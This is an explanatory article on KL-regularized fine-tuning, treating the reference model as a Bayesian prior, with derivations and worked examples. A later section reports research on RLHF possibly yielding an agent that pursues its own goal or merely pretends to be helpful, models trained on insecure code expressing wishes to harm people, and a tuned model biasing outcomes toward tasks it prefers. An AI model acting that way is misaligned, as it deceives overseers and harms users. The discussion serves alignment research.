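# The reference model as a prior in KL-regularized fine-tuning

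## Fine-tuning a language model while holding it near a reference model

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, and then to give responses that earn a high score, either from a model of human approval or from an automatic check that an answer is right. During this second stage, many developers add a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a fixed earlier version of the model. They calculate the drift using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory, so the practice is called KL-regularized fine-tuning.

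The penalty began as a safeguard, but it also ties the finished model closely to the reference. The exact solution of the penalized problem is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) therefore treat the reference as a Bayesian prior, the beliefs held before seeing the evidence.

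### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiply those probabilities along a response and the product is the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | h_1) · π(y_2 | h_2) · … · π(y_T | h_T),

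where h_t stands for the prompt plus the tokens of the response that come before position t. So for each prompt the model defines a distribution over every response it could write, and answering means drawing one sample. In reinforcement learning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy, and researchers use that word, and the letter π, for the language model under training.

Pretraining produces the first version of this distribution by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a far smaller set of chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations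 of good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the SFT objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones. A reward r(x, y) is a numerical score for a whole response, so it can distinguish these cases.

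In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to human comparisons. Ouyang's labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. The team then trained the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a check and keeps the rest of the procedure. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the check is usually an answer checker, a rule-based evaluator, or tests that run the code.

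Reinforcement learning draws responses from the current policy, scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. It can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ ln π(y | x) over sampled responses, so the update pushes up each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, so that a response with a below-average score becomes less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, computes this baseline from the scores of a group of responses.

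Maximizing reward alone goes wrong in two ways. First, a policy trained to maximize a learned reward will find text that the reward model scores too highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected unconstrained training on a sentiment score to produce incoherent continuations. Second, even with a flawless reward, the policy would lose variety. Korbak and colleagues observe that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best, so a model trained to write stories could end up writing the same one every time.

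### Measuring the drift

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy gave B a probability of 0, the KL divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

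The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the reference gives A 0.99 and B 0.01, and the policy splits evenly. KL(π‖π_ref) is then 1.61 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is only 0.64. Fine-tuning uses the first, which researchers call the reverse KL to the reference. This penalty is large when the policy puts a lot of probability where the reference puts little. It is almost zero for the opposite move. In this example, a policy that gives B zero probability has a penalty of 0.01 nats.

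Nobody can sum over every possible response of several hundred tokens. But the formula is an average, over responses drawn from the policy, of ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x), and the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ( ln π(y_t | h_t) − ln π_ref(y_t | h_t) ) ], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token terms. A sampled term is negative when the policy draws a token that is more probable under the reference model than under the policy. Averaged over the policy's choice of next token, however, each position's term is a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, so it cannot be negative. If a response has two tokens and the policy moves from 50/50 to 90/10 at both positions, the total is 0.74 nats, twice the 0.37 nats for a single token.

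Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes code that estimates the KL penalty in practice. It samples a response from the policy, computes each token's log-probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's. Longer responses can accumulate a larger penalty because the sum includes more tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for moving the penalty from the per-token reward, where it might discourage long chains of reasoning, to the training loss.

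### The penalized objective

Training with the penalty seeks the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second subtracts the policy's divergence from the reference, and the penalty strength β sets the exchange rate: how much reward one nat of drift must bring in to be worth it. A large β holds the policy near the reference.

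In the two-response example, moving from 99/1 to an even split produces a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news articles, the penalty is 0.16 units of reward. The move shifts 49 percentage points of probability from A to B, so B's reward must exceed A's by about 0.33 to offset the penalty. At β = 0.03, their setting for Reddit posts, a difference of about 0.1 is enough.

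One can also include the penalty in the reward and train on r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response. The penalty, by contrast, is spread over the tokens.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chat systems this way in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), and they split the penalty into two terms. The + ln π_ref term rewards the policy for choosing words that are probable under the reference model, which keeps the output realistic. The − ln π term rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, which counters the tendency of dialogue systems to repeat a few dull replies. Only the first term contains the reference model.

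Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, since the reward model was fitted to samples from the reference model. It also keeps the text coherent and on topic. In their style tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty for the rest, so the reference model was part of the definition of a good answer.

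The penalty is also limited because it averages over the training prompts and does not measure divergence on any others. InstructGPT's training included a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, but the model's scores still fell on several public language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues largely reversed these declines by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

### Where the penalty came from

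The idea is older than chat models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while paying for any deviation from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and tuned another copy to follow rules of composition, such as staying in key. The frozen copy supplied what they called the prior policy. (Their formula divides the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the KL term by β, which comes to the same thing with c = β.)

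In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. In the tuned versions almost none did, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A network tuned on the rules alone, with no frozen copy, drifted so far that its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original model, roughly what random choice among the 38 available notes and other actions would give.

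Their second test, on molecules written as strings of characters, had more mixed results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the tuned network favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the high probability that the pretrained network assigned to carbon. Simple strings also did well on other parts of the reward, so the prior was not the only cause. Still, this is an early example of a tuned model retaining its reference model's biases.

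Ziegler and colleagues, citing this work, applied the penalty to a pretrained transformer, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using rewards fitted to human choices. For some tasks they set a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. The target for cheerful story continuations was 10 nats over 24 tokens. At that target, a typical sampled token is about one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and a typical full continuation is about 22,000 times as likely.

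Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for general instructions. Labelers preferred the answers of Ouyang's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF then became the standard way to finish training chat models. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still penalize KL from a reference as of 2026, but his *Lecture 10* covers several recent recipes for reasoning and tool-using models that omit the penalty.

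### Which model serves as the reference

In RLHF, the reference is most often the SFT model. The policy also starts from this model, so the two are identical at the first step of training and the penalty is zero. RLVR follows the same pattern, but the starting point varies more. *CLIPO* (2026) describes the reference as usually the policy's initial checkpoint, and in *Beyond Normalization* (2026) it is a base model with no further training.

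The reference model is not neutral. An SFT reference reflects every choice that went into its demonstrations. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from contractors who had passed a screening test, working on prompts that were more than 96% English, and the team chose the final SFT model by its score under the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on posts from an approved list of Reddit forums, and kept only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. A model trained this way presumably gives little probability to an eighty-token summary, so the KL term penalizes the policy for writing one, even if a reader would have liked it. Sampling settings can also affect the reference. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened their pretrained model's distribution, making likely tokens even likelier, before using it as the reference.

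Their summarization results suggest that the starting model can matter a great deal. Policies tuned directly from the pretrained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles and 71% of the time on Reddit posts. When the team started from a supervised summarizer instead, with the same kind and amount of human feedback, the figures fell to 30% and 6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the starting weights and the samples that labelers saw during training also changed.

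*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a model pretrained on web text as "a convenient initialization – not a principled one". This base model usually serves as both the starting point and the reference, so it strongly influences the final model. Developers use it because it is available and writes fluently. Nobody chose its distribution to represent how an assistant should behave, and web text carries harmful biases, for instance about demographic groups, that can persist through RLHF. An SFT stage before RLHF changes the distribution but doesn't remove the base model's influence, since SFT itself starts from the base model. The paper classes the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF.

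The reference model's influence is hard to trace because the same model can also affect training through the reward. If confident-sounding answers tend to be the correct ones in the base model's output, the reward model will learn to favor confidence, and training will reinforce it even without the KL penalty. In InstructGPT, the SFT model served as the reference, but it also supplied the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model, and most of the responses that labelers compared. To find out how the choice of reference affects a tuned model, one has to separate the effect of the penalized objective itself from the other ways the same model influenced training.

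## The best policy is the reference reweighted by the reward

The effect of the penalized objective itself can be worked out with algebra. If we ignore the limits of neural networks and training and allow any probability distribution over responses, exactly one distribution maximizes reward minus penalty, and it has a short formula.

### Deriving the target distribution

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The objective is

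J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

and the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that adds the term λ · (1 − Σ π(y)) to the objective. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0.

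Solving for the logarithm gives

ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β.

Only the first term on the right depends on the response. After exponentiating both sides, the second term becomes a constant factor, the same for every response, and it has to take whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the solution, the target distribution, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

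The best policy, π*, is obtained by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescaling. It is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave. Fan's proof requires β to be positive, Z to be finite (rewards with an upper limit guarantee this), and the policy to give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. The last condition doesn't exclude the best policy, since the penalty for breaking it would be infinite, but it means that π* can't produce a response the reference model would never produce.

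One can check the result without calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln π*(y) − β · ln π_ref(y) + β · ln Z. Put this in place of the reward in J(π), and the two terms with ln π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and Ortega's *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) both state this identity. The first term does not depend on the policy, so raising the objective is the same as lowering the policy's reverse KL to the target π*, which reaches zero only when the two match. This divergence differs from the penalty, which measures the policy's distance from the reference rather than from π*.

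The constant β · ln Z is the best score any policy can get. In practice nobody can compute it exactly, because Z sums over every possible response.

### Three answers and three penalty strengths

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best answer is also the least likely. At β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the target probabilities.

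| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Target at β = 4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

At β = 1, the target's score is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, which equals ln 1.75, consistent with the identity. A policy that always answered C would earn the full reward of 2 but diverge from the reference by 3.00 nats, so it would score −1.00, lower than the unchanged reference's 0.35.

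Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and gives the most useful form of the result:

ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

The log-odds between two responses under the target are their log-odds under the reference plus their reward difference divided by β. In the example, the reference favors A over C by 14 to 1. C's reward is higher by 2, which at β = 1 multiplies C's odds by e², or about 7.4, so A stays ahead. C overtakes A only when 2/β exceeds ln 14, which means β must be below about 0.76.

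If two responses earn the same reward, the target keeps them in the same proportion as the reference. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. The reward gap needed to cancel a preference in the reference grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so a fairly small gap can overcome long odds. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.69 cancels a thousand-to-one preference, and 1.38 cancels a million-to-one preference.

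The formula reweights whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. The target's probability for the next token is the reference's probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible completions after that token, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1, an opening from which the reference reaches a correct answer once in a hundred tries gains a factor of about 221 over an opening from which it never does. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.02. So a token's gain depends on what the reference would write after it, and a promising first step that the reference rarely follows with a correct answer gains little unless β is small.

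### The Bayesian reading

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, β sets the weight of the evidence. The smaller β is, the more the evidence changes the prior.

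In their appendix, they treat exp(r/β) as a probability by introducing a binary variable O, the "optimality variable". With β = 1, they set the probability that O = 1, given response y, to exp(r(y)). This requires that no reward be above zero, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of y given O = 1 is then exactly π*, and Z is the overall probability that O = 1. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so the target is the reference's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

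The variable O can be understood as a coin flip. Suppose we draw a response from the reference, flip a coin that lands heads with probability exp(r(y)/β), and keep the response only if it lands heads. The kept responses follow π* exactly, without any training. If some rewards are positive, we can first subtract the maximum reward from all of them, provided a maximum exists, and this doesn't change π*. For the three answers at β = 1, we keep every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As, or about one draw in four overall. When the reference rarely produces high-reward responses, we discard nearly every draw.

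Training avoids this by a method that statisticians call variational inference. When a posterior is too unwieldy to use directly, they choose a manageable family of distributions and look for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution that the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues show that ln p(O = 1) can never be smaller than

E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π,

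for any policy π. Statisticians know this kind of bound as the evidence lower bound, and it is the penalized objective with β = 1. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), the same quantity as in the identity above. So in training with a KL penalty, the network approximates the posterior.

This mathematics was known before 2022. In the 2000s, Emanuel Todorov studied control problems in which the controller incurs a KL penalty for changing how a system behaves on its own. He showed that the exponential of the value function then obeys a linear equation, which one can solve by averaging backward from the outcomes, much like the next-token average above. Bert Kappen found a related structure for noisy systems in continuous time, where one can estimate the best control by simulating random paths of the uncontrolled system and weighting each path by the exponential of its reward. Sergey Levine's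 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference brought this work together around the optimality variable, and Korbak and colleagues credit it as the general framework behind their argument.

The control literature also covers systems that act in several steps. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents, with a whole trajectory in place of a single response. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives the step-by-step version. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference, so they cancel, and the KL penalty applies only to the agent's own choices. Levine's tutorial discusses a problem that arises when the environment is random. Reweighting trajectories by reward makes lucky outcomes more probable along with good decisions, but a policy can't control luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket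 that wins once in a million looks like an excellent decision in the reweighted trajectories. The problem doesn't arise for a model that writes a response and then gets a score.

The Bayesian reading adds no new algebra. According to Korbak and colleagues, it is useful mainly because it separates deciding which distribution would be a good one from finding a way to sample from it, or from something close to it. Either step can fail on its own. If a tuned model behaves badly, the target may have been wrong because the reward missed what people care about, or the target may have been fine and training stopped far away from it.

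The target can also be defined with a filter instead of a reward. To stop a dialogue system from cursing, Korbak and colleagues multiply the reference by a filter b(y) and rescale. The filter should be 1 for a response without a curse and 0 for one with a curse. (The paper's text swaps these values by mistake.) Responses with curses then have zero probability, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

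Reinforcement learning approximates π* by minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). Fan shows that one can instead sample responses from the reference, weight each by exp(r/β), and run supervised fine-tuning on the weighted set, which minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). The two methods give the same policy if the network can match π* exactly, but generally give different ones if it can't.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward alone collapses the output, while methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution, without reinforcement learning, work about as well as KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalized methods succeed because they match a distribution. The argument is good for stories or open conversation, where repeating a single answer is a failure,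 but weaker for a question with one right answer, where the model should concentrate on that answer. Korbak and colleagues allow in a footnote that one may want only the best output in tasks like translation, though they add that a full distribution still helps in measuring uncertainty. The argument also doesn't explain why a developer who wants variety should want the reference model's variety in particular. A developer who valued diverse answers for their own sake could put diversity in the reward.

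### A pass/fail reward turns into conditioning

With one kind of reward the Bayesian language becomes literal. Let the reward be 1 if a response passes some test and 0 if it fails, and let p be the reference's probability of passing. The formula multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Suppose p = 0.01. At β = 1 the target passes 2.7% of the time, at β = 0.25 it passes 36% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it passes 99.6% of the time. As β goes to zero the failures vanish. The passing responses all have the same reward, so they keep their proportions, and the target becomes

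π*(y) → π_ref( y | y passes ).

This is the reference's distribution conditioned on the response passing. Sampling from the reference and discarding failures gives the same distribution. Its KL divergence from the reference is −ln p, or 4.6 nats when p = 0.01, so the divergence grows as passing responses become rarer.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts camera images and gets a reward of 1 if there is a cat in the frame. The paper describes maximizing this reward as equivalent to conditioning on a cat being there. But if the penalty coefficient β is exactly zero, a policy that produces the same picture of the same cat every time also gets the maximum reward. The equivalence holds only in the limit as β approaches zero, where the policy produces cat images in the same relative proportions as the reference.

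For graded rewards, letting β go to zero is less useful because it leaves only the responses tied for the highest reward, which in the three-answer example is just C. At intermediate values of β, the only event the target is conditioned on is the coin landing heads.

### How far the Bayesian reading goes

The coin is also the weakest part of the Bayesian reading. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood describes how observed data came about. Here, nobody observes that O = 1. A reward model produces a score, and O is defined so that the score becomes a log-likelihood. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and π* a Gibbs posterior, a statistical term for the result of updating beliefs with a loss function when no real likelihood is available.

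Ortega asks when the update is literally Bayesian, meaning that π_ref and π* are both conditional distributions of a single probability model that includes the evidence as a variable. KL-regularized objectives do not generally have this property, so one has to assume it. Under that assumption, the reward divided by β must equal, up to a constant for each prompt, the log of the factor by which the evidence changes the response's probability. A reward designed for other reasons, such as a politeness score minus a length penalty, might not meet that condition for any evidence anyone could name.

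Any distribution q that the reference covers can also be written as a posterior in this way. Setting the reward to β · ln( q(y) / π_ref(y) ) makes the target π* exactly q. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses this construction to make the penalized objective recover a mixture distribution picked in advance. Because almost any π* can be written as a posterior, the Bayesian reading is informative only to the extent that the reward measures something like evidence.

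Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property, and using the log of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, reweighting the reference by this reward is a Bayesian update on the output having the property, provided that the estimates are accurate. Reward models fitted to human comparisons come fairly close, because their score differences are log odds of preference. If labelers prefer one response to another by three to one, then at β = 1 its odds against the other response triple. At β = 0.1, the same preference multiplies the odds by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, as if ten labelers had independently given the verdict that only one gave.

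Bayes' rule would fix β at 1 in these cases, but developers tune it. When Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hit a target divergence, they were, in Bayesian terms, deciding how far the beliefs should move and then weighting the evidence to produce that change. This may be sensible engineering, particularly when the reward model is unreliable far from the reference, but it isn't inference.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β and doesn't explain a pattern that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022. Throughout RLHF training, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target's average reward exceeds the reference's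 by σ · √(2 · KL), whatever the value of β. But this result compares exact solutions at different penalty strengths, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked policies during training, which need not be exact solutions for any β.

### Does RLHF condition a predictive model?

More ambitiously, the prior can be read as a distribution over whatever produces the responses, rather than over the responses themselves. Suppose that, for some question, the reference's text looks like the work of a careful author 90% of the time and a careless author 10% of the time, and that the careful author is right 80% of the time and the careless one 20%. Conditioning on a correct answer raises the careful author's share from 90% to 97%. For this question, reweighting the answers is equivalent to updating on which author is writing.

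The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so it has no implications for prompts that were not in training. If the tuned model also becomes more careful on other prompts, that is because of how the network generalizes, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

Hubinger and colleagues call this idea the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They start from the view that a pretrained language model predicts what text would appear in the world given what has come before. The hypothesis is that a model trained with RLHF still does this, but under some condition set by the reward. They worry that RLHF could instead produce an agent that pursues a goal of its own and gives high-reward answers because doing so serves that goal. If the hypothesis is true, developers can work on choosing a safe condition, but changing the condition wouldn't help with such an agent, which would go on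 pursuing its goal. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

Their argument for the hypothesis relies partly on the derivation of π*. If training with a KL penalty approaches the reweighted reference, then the penalty is a way to make the hypothesis true. They also point out that training begins from a model that is already predictive, which should matter a lot if the result of training depends heavily on its starting point.

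Hubinger and colleagues base their case against this view on what might be easier to learn in training. To predict text by people who plan, a model needs some machinery for planning. If the starting point matters a lot, a model rewarded for being helpful might begin by predicting a very helpful agent, and training might then keep the planning machinery and discard the rest of the prediction. If the starting point matters little and training favors simple solutions, the problem is how complicated the condition is. A prompt supplies the condition, but after RLHF the weights have to encode it, and a complicated condition could take more to encode than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues expect a KL penalty, or some pretraining mixed into the RLHF, to help in the first case by forcing the model to stay good at general prediction.

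Even if the hypothesis holds, it may be unclear which condition the reward corresponds to. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. Rewarding images that people find beautiful could select for a more beautiful world or for one particular rater's tastes. Mode collapse, which is common in models after RLHF, has also been taken as evidence that real training departs from the exact solution.

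In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a related view from Anthropic. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat "fine-tuning = conditioning" as a stricter claim, in which each training example is evidence about the hidden context behind the text, and they think this claim is somewhat stronger than the research supports.

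Some of that evidence does look like Bayesian updating. Models trained to write insecure code, with no explanation, later express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This update makes sense because an author who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code no longer has this broad effect. That also fits Bayesian updating, because complying with a request is little evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite findings that training and prompting shift a model's traits through the same internal representations. The prior seems to matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of text about misaligned or well-behaved AI. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, more text about either kind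 of AI made the models behave more like that kind after post-training.

Other findings fit this view badly. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a dice problem on heads or a script for poisoning a city's water on tails. Asked to continue the user's text at the point where the coin lands, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the tuned model leaned toward the outcome with the preferred task, while its pretrained version usually stayed near 50%. A pure predictor would not favor the outcome the Assistant prefers. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, which would make the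 evidence look more favorable to their view than it should.

How far an update spreads also varies in ways that plain conditioning doesn't predict. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models by supervised fine-tuning, using two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. When they trained a model to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to many other prompts, while training under some more unusual personas left it largely confined to the prompt used. The farther a prompt's internal representation was from the model's default one before training, the less the behavior spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. This suggests that training updates something like a shared default character in some cases and a local one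 in others, and a theory of conditioning would have to predict which.

Most of this evidence doesn't test whether reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a conditioned version of the reference model. The insecure-code experiments and the 120 models used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, with no reward and no KL penalty, so their results are evidence about how networks generalize from training data.

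Large-scale reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues note that networks with random initial weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so the method can create goal-directed behavior with no characters to select from. They expect the idea that post-training only draws out what was already there to hold less well as post-training grows. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable, which is odd if training only chooses among humanlike characters. Another post, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, notes that such training can now use as much computation as pretraining or more, which gives the chosen character ample opportunity to drift.

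Both arguments are strongest when the penalty is weak or absent. Reasoning that people can't read is usually improbable under the reference, so a large β would penalize it heavily. With a small β, even the exact target can contain strange text if the reference gives it some probability and the reward is high enough. With no penalty, the objective no longer favors the reference's proportions, and any resemblance to a conditioned reference has to come from the starting weights and the training process.

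## What training reaches in practice, with and without the penalty

A training run starts from an initial policy and improves it in small steps, using a limited number of sampled responses, rather than computing π* directly. It can stop far from π*. In some widely used code, the steps don't lead toward π* at all, because the code follows the gradient of a different penalty.

### Why a trained policy differs from the target

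A training run may never sample the response it needs to reinforce. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the target solves it 69% of the time. But a run that draws 16 responses to this problem on each of ten passes through the training set draws only 160 in total, and the chance that any of them is correct is about 1.6%. If all of them fail, they earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

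Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tracked its success rate on a few test questions during training. The rate hardly changed on questions where the reference model's success rate was zero.

The policy also has to use the same parameters for every prompt, while the formula for π* treats each prompt separately. An update on one problem therefore changes the answers to others. This can help, since a method learned on easy problems may let the policy solve a hard one that it never solved by chance. But sharing parameters can also mean that no setting of them matches π* on every prompt, in which case even perfect training reaches only the nearest policy the network can represent.

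Training usually stops early as well. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a single number that sets the log-odds of passing, the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. The gradient is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, so progress is slow when the policy has the most to gain. Sampling noise also limits how close the policy gets to π*. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) includes an experiment on a problem small enough to compute π* exactly. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π* and then leveled off at a distance that depended on the number of samples per update.

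### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training code has three common ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Researchers call them k1, k2 and k3 after a 2020 note by John Schulman. Write ρ for π_ref(y)/π(y), the ratio of a sampled token's probability under the reference to its probability under the policy. Then

k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½ · (ln ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

k1 is the plain log-ratio in Lambert's code. k3 adds ρ − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1. k2 is biased, but only slightly when the two models are close.

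Training code can either subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, which makes responses with a large penalty less likely, or put it in the loss and differentiate it. Neither placement is automatically right. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each response and which responses the policy produces. Placing the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and placing it in the reward captures only the second.

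In the earlier example, the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the true KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.37.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient if placed in the reward | Gradient if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | Correct | Zero on average |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | Wrong | Correct |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | Wrong | That of KL(π_ref‖π) |

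Putting k1 in the reward penalizes A and gives B a bonus, which pulls the policy back toward B, the response it now uses less than the reference does. Putting k3 in the reward penalizes B far more than A, which pushes the policy even farther from B and from the reference. In this example, k2 also pushes the policy away from the reference.

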